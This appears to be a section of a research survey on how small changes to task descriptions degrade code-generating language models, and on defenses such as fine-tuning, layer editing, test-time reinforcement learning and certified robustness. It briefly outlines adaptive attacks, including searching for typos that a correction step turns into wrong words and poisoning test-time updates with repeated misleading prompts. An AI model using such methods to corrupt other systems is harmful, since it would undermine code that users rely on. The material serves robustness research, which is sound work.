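RealSWE did not test the leading models of its time, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Two studies from October 2026 tested models of that class, but neither measured the effect of small changes to the description of a programming task.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on office work and on tasks that use several software applications. They removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors. Each change affected either the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. A language model wrote the changes and another checked that the task remained solvable. If a change removed necessary information, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

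Every model did worse on average. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5% to 80.6% and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0% to 68.2%. On the software tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 34.0% to 29.7% and Claude Opus 5 from 32.0% to 28.3%. Each set had only 25 original tasks, so a single task is worth 4 points, about the size of each model's drop on the software tasks.

These averages combine all four targets, so they don't show how GPT-5.6-Sol or Opus 5 responded to changes in the request alone. Xu and colleagues give separate results for each kind of change only for five other models. For those five, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging change on the software tasks.

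The researchers also examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the changed one. The model rarely questioned the altered input and often passed on wrong information without checking it. Because the researchers selected only failures, these cases don't show how often the model noticed a problem and recovered.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 coding-agent systems, including some that used newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It introduced a relevant change partway through a task, then compared each agent's work with an uninterrupted continuation from the same saved state. Agents often failed after the change on tasks they completed without it. This measures how well an agent adapts to new circumstances, not how sensitive it is to wording.

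These tests on the strongest models used changes prepared in advance, and none searched for the most harmful change for each model within a stated limit. The typo test of GPT-5.4 set a limit of 10% of words, but it chose the typos at random and didn't ask the model to write programs. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* made much smaller changes, but these were also random, and it tested older models. The share of the newest models' programs that a determined attacker could break is therefore unknown.

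### Which results can be compared

Both RealSWE and Mahmud and colleagues used SWE-bench tasks, but their similar losses (6.4 points on average and 6.7 points at most, respectively) come from different kinds of changes. RealSWE removed information from requests and changed their style, while Mahmud and colleagues made harmless edits to existing code. The table shows which comparisons each study supports.

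| Study | Change and its limit | Score | Can be compared | Cannot be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* | Seven docstring changes, no common limit | Average relative change, up or down | Prompts with and without pseudocode, roughly | Drops in other studies, because gains count as losses here |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Ten docstring changes, five versions each | Robust drop | Java, C++ and JavaScript; ReCode's Python results for the same model, roughly | Average drops |
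| Fang and colleagues | Up to five capitals, 15% synonyms, or translation | Ratio of two drops | Full and reduced precision of one model | The size of the drop in any other study |
| Zhu and colleagues | One typo in 10% of words | Average drop in accuracy | GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning | Code generation, because the tasks and tests differ |
| Kim and colleagues, wording | One casual rewrite with the same information | Average change in tasks solved | Models in the same study | Typos or worst-case attacks |
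| Kim and colleagues, information | One type of information removed | Average change in tasks solved | Types of information | Robustness scores, because more fixes become reasonable |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Harmless edits to existing code | Average drop in tasks solved | Agents and models on the same tasks | Changes to the request |
| Xu and colleagues | Twelve kinds of change, only three of them to the request | Average drop over all kinds | Models on the same set of tasks, roughly | Small changes to a programming task |
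| *SWE-Shift* | A relevant change during the work | Success after the change | Agents in the same study | Any test in which the task stays the same |

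## Making code generators less fragile

Strong models still lose accuracy when a description contains errors. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* added keyboard typos to HumanEval prompts, changing about 13% of the characters. GPT-5's score fell from 97.6% to 87.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 98.2% to 95.1%. The paper used only embedding similarity to check that the prompts kept their meaning, so some failures may come from descriptions that had lost necessary information.

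Defenses either change the model or repair the task description before the model uses it. The hardest tests of a defense involve kinds of description changes that weren't used to develop it, and attackers who know about it.

### Training on changed descriptions

After attacking the AlgoLisp models, Anand and colleagues added changed descriptions to the training data and called the result AlgoLisp++. Each new description kept its original program. Their software deleted, inserted or replaced about 10% of the words in some descriptions, and translated others into German and back. In a few more, it substituted a random word for the one that most influenced a trained model. Protected words, such as "sum" and "prime", made up about a tenth of the vocabulary. The training set grew from 79,214 to 142,644 descriptions, and its vocabulary from 292 words to 3,152.

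The table gives each model's error rate before and after training on the larger set.

| Change | SketchAdapt | Vanilla AutoCoder | Gated AutoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% → 5.6% | 3.2% → 5.7% | 3.7% → 5.3% |
| Redundancy removal | 4.7% → 3.7% | 3.7% → 3.2% | 3.2% → 4.2% |
| Synonym replacement | 5.7% → 4.4% | 8.1% → 4.7% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
| Voice conversion | 70.2% → 19.6% | 24.9% → 24.4% | 24.4% → 23.6% |
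| Variable change | 48.0% → 41.5% | 42.5% → 36.0% | 42.5% → 34.4% |
| Variable interchange | 70.0% → 67.9% | 67.7% → 62.5% | 67.2% → 67.7% |

SketchAdapt's average error over the five attacks fell from 39.7% to 27.4%, and more than four fifths of that improvement was on voice conversion attacks. The translations in the new training data may explain this. In the published example, translation moves "given arrays of numbers a and b" from the start of the sentence to the end, the same reordering that had caused SketchAdapt to fail, so the training data contained something very similar to the attack. However, the two AutoCoders had the same data and hardly improved on voice conversion, so this explanation is incomplete.

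Swapped variables are a better test of a change not seen in training, because none of the operations swaps names. The gains on this test were small or absent. Adding swaps would have required new programs too, because a swap changes which program is correct.

Training a model to produce the original program from a changed description can also teach it to ignore words that matter. One new description replaced "the same" with "the integers", so the task became checking whether an array "reads the integers from both ends". The model still had to produce the program for the original task.

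Accuracy on unchanged descriptions fell for all three models. SketchAdapt's fell from 0.958 to 0.944, and Vanilla AutoCoder's error rose by more than three quarters.

### Fine-tuning larger models

Liu and colleagues tried the same idea on open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (February 2026). They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on about 30,000 pairs of instructions and answers. One version of each model learned from the unchanged pairs, and others from pairs whose instructions contained typos, synonyms, translations or changes of tense. The first version is an important control, because any extra training on coding tasks may help.

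The table gives averages for HumanEval. The changed test descriptions mix all nine kinds of change, and so does the changed training data.

| Model version | Original descriptions solved | Changed descriptions solved | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on unchanged data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on changed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

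Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Changing the training data raised scores by half a point on changed descriptions but lowered them by a full point on the originals. The half-point gain depends on CodeLlama 7B, which counts twice in the averages because the researchers tested it at two numerical precisions. Without it, the models trained on changed data did slightly worse on changed descriptions than the controls. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

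The 78% drop before fine-tuning is suspiciously large. StarCoderBase-1B fell from 15.3% to 3.4% on sentence-level changes, and two of the three changes in that group only alter the tense. In ReCode, tense changes had almost no effect on CodeGen-16B-mono. Some other difference between the two sets of prompts may have lowered the untuned models' scores, and fine-tuning of any kind may have removed that effect.

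Liu and colleagues also tested StarCoderBase-1B on levels of change missing from its training data. After training on word changes alone, the model solved 17.1% of the original tasks and 16.8% of those with sentence changes, a relative drop of 1.75%. The control's relative drop was 11.27%, from 21.3% to 18.9%. The specially trained model had a smaller drop because it had solved fewer of the original tasks, and it still solved fewer of the changed tasks than the control. In four of the six tests on an untrained level, the specially trained versions solved fewer tasks than the control.

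Training data with 50% to 70% of the instructions changed gave the best balance. Doubling the data reduced the relative drop for four of the six models, but tripling the data brought little further improvement.

### Editing one layer

*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CREME, a smaller intervention that changes a single part of the model. It needs only one original description and one changed version of it. In the paper's example, CodeLlama 7B correctly wrote `pow(2, n, p)` for 2<sup>n</sup> modulo *p*, but wrote `(n * 2) % p` when the description contained the typos "mmodulo" and "numerixs".

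A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, to the next. CREME first looks for the layer where the typo matters most. It runs the model on the changed description but replaces one layer's hidden states with those from the original, then tests the resulting programs. If *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the success rate after a replacement at layer ℓ, the share of the loss that it restores is

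$$\frac{A_\ell-A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{changed}}}.$$

CREME then adjusts one matrix in the layer with the highest share, in at most 20 steps, to reduce

$$\text{MSE}(h_{\text{changed}},\,h_{\text{original}})+0.1\cdot\text{MSE}(h'_{\text{original}},\,h_{\text{original}}).$$

MSE is the average squared difference, *h* stands for the hidden states at that layer, and *h*′<sub>original</sub> is their value for the original description after the edit. Reducing the left-hand part makes the model process the typo like the correct word, while the right-hand part penalises changes to how it processes the original description.

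The main comparison tested CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval and MBPP, using descriptions with either deleted prepositions or a missing letter plus a keyboard typo. On average, the models solved 69% of the selected tasks from the original descriptions and 23% from the changed ones. After the model edit, they solved 37% from the changed descriptions. Liu and colleagues report this as a gain of 63%, but most of the loss remains. The edit changed scores on the complete sets of original descriptions by less than one point.

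Some of the recovery may be due to chance, because the test includes only tasks whose score had fallen by at least 30 points. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because on the same tasks CREME recovered 37% of the lost success on average, while another editing method, DINM, recovered 5%.

Across 20 kinds of change to the task description, CREME recovered an average of 30% of the lost performance, but only 16% when the change was a rephrased sentence. Its loss function compares hidden states token by token, which suits a typo better than a new sentence structure. Each edit to the model was tested on new tasks, but only with the kind of change it was made for. It is unknown whether an edit for typos also helps with synonyms, or whether one model can combine all 20 edits.

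### Adapting the model while it is in use

NTRL-Code, the method in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (September 2026), needs neither clean descriptions nor tests. It updates the model from the noisy descriptions it receives:

1. **Correct.** The model rewrites the noisy description. If the length changes by more than half, the method discards the rewrite and keeps the noisy text.
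2. **Choose a target.** The model writes 64 programs from the result. Software replaces their variable names with standard ones, groups programs with the same structure and takes one from the largest group.
3. **Reward.** The model writes 32 programs from the noisy description. Each earns a reward for resembling the target, for having a valid format and for avoiding repetition.
4. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes programs with high rewards more likely.

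Across three models, three benchmarks and three kinds of noise, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 3 to 4 points. The method also helped on clean descriptions, where DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B gained an average of 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 on noisy ones. On HumanEval, the model gained 2.5 points with typos and 3.1 without, so the gap between the two scores grew from 11.0 to 11.6 points. Most of the benefit is therefore better coding in general, and the model remains almost as sensitive to wording.

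The correction step contributed less than its place in the method suggests. On HumanEval prompts with typos, the length check rejected 74% of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's rewrites. The targets were also unreliable. Only 54% passed the tests, compared with 45% of programs picked at random.

Adapting the model to paraphrases raised its HumanEval score on descriptions with typos from 53.0% to 53.7%, which is one more task. With synonyms, it solved three more. The method requires a lot of computation, with 96 programs per description in each update, and access to the model's weights.

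### Correcting the description first

A simpler approach is to leave the model unchanged and have it or another model clean up the task description first. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that this "self-denoising" did better on average than the other methods it compared, but tested it only on classification tasks.

The results are much less consistent for code. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* had three models correct each description repeatedly until the text stopped changing. The effect ranged from a gain of 4.3 points to a loss of 6.6 across 27 combinations of model, benchmark and noise, and averaged almost exactly zero.

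A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, was no safer as an editor. It lowered scores on paraphrased descriptions by an average of 12.6 points, and in one combination the score fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. A drop this large suggests that the rewriting removed something every task needed, perhaps the function name that the tests call.

Liu and colleagues saw the same inconsistency when they compared self-denoising with CREME. Self-denoising lowered the score in six of eight settings, once from 22.0% to 6.2%, but raised it from 19.0% to 44.4% in another. They suggest that CodeLlama failed because it had not been trained to follow instructions, and that rewrites of long descriptions are more likely to drift from the original meaning.

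Small changes in meaning matter more in a task description than in a text to classify, so it is safest to correct only obvious misspellings and leave numbers, names and comparisons unchanged.

### Asking the user

If the task description lacks necessary information, a correction step can only fill the gap with a guess. A clarifying question can recover the information, as the ClarifyCodeBench results showed, but models seldom produce one.

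Training on noisy prompts doesn't seem to teach code generators to ask for clarification. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* tested NTRL-Code on 57 prompts that had missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, or that combined several tasks. The number of acceptable answers rose from six to eight, and GPT-5's average rating of how well the answers handled the flaw rose from 1.49 to 1.61 out of 5.

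Answering questions takes time, and a model that asks about every typo would soon annoy the user. A restatement of the task with an example is quicker to check. For the MBPP task about words of at least 4 characters, the model could state that "four" counts and "two" doesn't, and the user would easily notice a misreading. None of these studies measured how many failures such a check would prevent. The check also requires a person who knows what the program should do, which an automated pipeline may not have.

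### Attackers who know the remedy

All of these tests on code generators used changes prepared in advance. Liu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker but didn't search for wording that would make their fine-tuned models fail. The studies of AlgoLisp++, CREME and NTRL-Code didn't run new attacks on the repaired models either.

Defences often fail once the attacker adapts, as defensive distillation did for images. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that text models trained on one attack usually resist it well but are weaker against others.

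Each remedy can be attacked in its own way. An attacker can repeat the search against a fine-tuned or edited model. If there is a correction step, the attacker can search against the corrector and the generator together for a typo that the corrector turns into the wrong word. NTRL-Code may also create a new weakness. It trains the model toward the program structure the model produces most often, so someone who submits many descriptions that lead to the same mistake might cause the updates to reinforce it.

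### What a certificate would prove

A certificate would end this contest, within its limits. It is a proof that no change within the budget alters the outcome, whatever search the attacker uses. For a code generator *M*, it would state that

$$M(z)\in S(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } d(x,z)\le\delta,$$

where *S*(*x*) is again the set of correct programs for the original description. Two methods give proofs of this type for text classifiers under edit distance.

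**Lipschitz bounds** limit how fast a model's scores can change. Let *g*(*x*) be the classifier's margin, the score of the chosen label minus the next-highest score. If no single edit can change the margin by more than *G*, the label is safe for *g*(*x*)/*G* edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.6 and *G* = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate *G* by multiplying together the largest amplification that each layer can cause. Inside the network the text is a sequence of vectors, so they use a version of edit distance in which replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total. During training, they also divide each layer's output by the bound on that layer's amplification, which keeps *G* at or below 1.

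The guarantee comes with a large drop in accuracy. On one-sentence film reviews, a classifier with ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy but could not certify any reviews. The restricted classifier reached 66.6% accuracy and could certify only 7.2% of the reviews.

The proofs also miss many safe texts. A full test of every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62% of the news articles always kept their correct label. The bound proved this for 39%, but it took about a hundredth of a second per article, while the full test took 29 seconds.

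**Randomised smoothing** replaces one prediction with a vote. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that randomly deletes parts of the input, and Huang and colleagues extended it to text with several possible labels. Their software deletes each word with probability *p*, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most frequent label.

If an attacker replaces *r* words, all *r* of them disappear with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>, and the remaining text is then the same as it would have been without the attack. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>. The same limit on the number of edits turns out to hold when the attacker also inserts or deletes words. If μ<sub>1</sub> is a lower bound on the winner's share and μ<sub>2</sub> an upper bound on the runner-up's, the label is safe for

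$$r=\left\lfloor\log_{p}\!\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

word edits. With *p* = 0.9, μ<sub>1</sub> = 0.95 and μ<sub>2</sub> = 0.03, that is five.

Huang and colleagues deleted 80% to 95% of the words. The median guarantee covered two edits for news items averaging 38 words and eight for articles averaging 385. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and each certified prediction took 5,000 runs of the classifier. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence because the vote is taken over a sample of the possible deletions.

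They also attacked the smoothed classifier directly, with access to its confidence scores. Under TextFooler's attack, an ordinary classifier was still correct on 22.1% of the short news items, and the smoothed one on 56.1%. But their ten-minute limit favours the defence, because attacks that ran out of time counted as failures.

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) combines voting with correction by having the language model repair each damaged text before classifying it. This improved accuracy by 19.7% over the next-best method on news items attacked with DeepWordBug, but lowered accuracy by 1.2% on unattacked text.

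### Where the proof breaks for programs

Smoothing takes a vote among programs generated from randomly altered versions of the task description. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the votes would be split among many programs. A researcher could instead run the programs on a fixed set of inputs and count those with the same outputs as one choice. This would fix the vote, but randomly deleting words from the description can still remove requirements that define the task.

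In "find all words which are at least 4 characters long", the 4 survives deletion with probability 1 − *p*. Without it the model can only guess, so, lucky guesses aside, the correct behaviour gets at most a share of 1 − *p* of the votes. Yet the formula certifies even a single edit only if

$$\mu_1-\mu_2\ \ge\ 2(1-p).$$

The winning behaviour's lead over the runner-up can't exceed its share of the votes, so the correct behaviour can't be certified at any deletion rate. By contrast, a news article about football is still recognisable from a fifth of its words.

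The failure is appropriate, because a certificate that covered the change from 4 to 5 would prove that the model ignores the change. The obstacle disappears only if the 4 can also be inferred from something outside the deleted text, such as a worked example.

Lipschitz bounds fail at a different step. A classifier has one margin per text, but a generator chooses a token perhaps 50 times for a short program, and every choice needs a margin large enough to withstand the edits. If `==` scores only slightly higher than `!=` at one position, the whole program cannot be certified. The proof would also be stricter than necessary, because it would guarantee the same text when the same behaviour is enough.

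Before that, someone would have to find *G*. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers have no finite bound of this kind in general, and that tokenizers have no known bound. Their method covers only small convolutional classifiers that read single characters.

A useful certificate for code would have to cover a set of changes that people have already judged harmless, rather than every change within a given edit distance. A small set can be tested completely, but neither method yet offers a way to avoid testing every change in a larger one.
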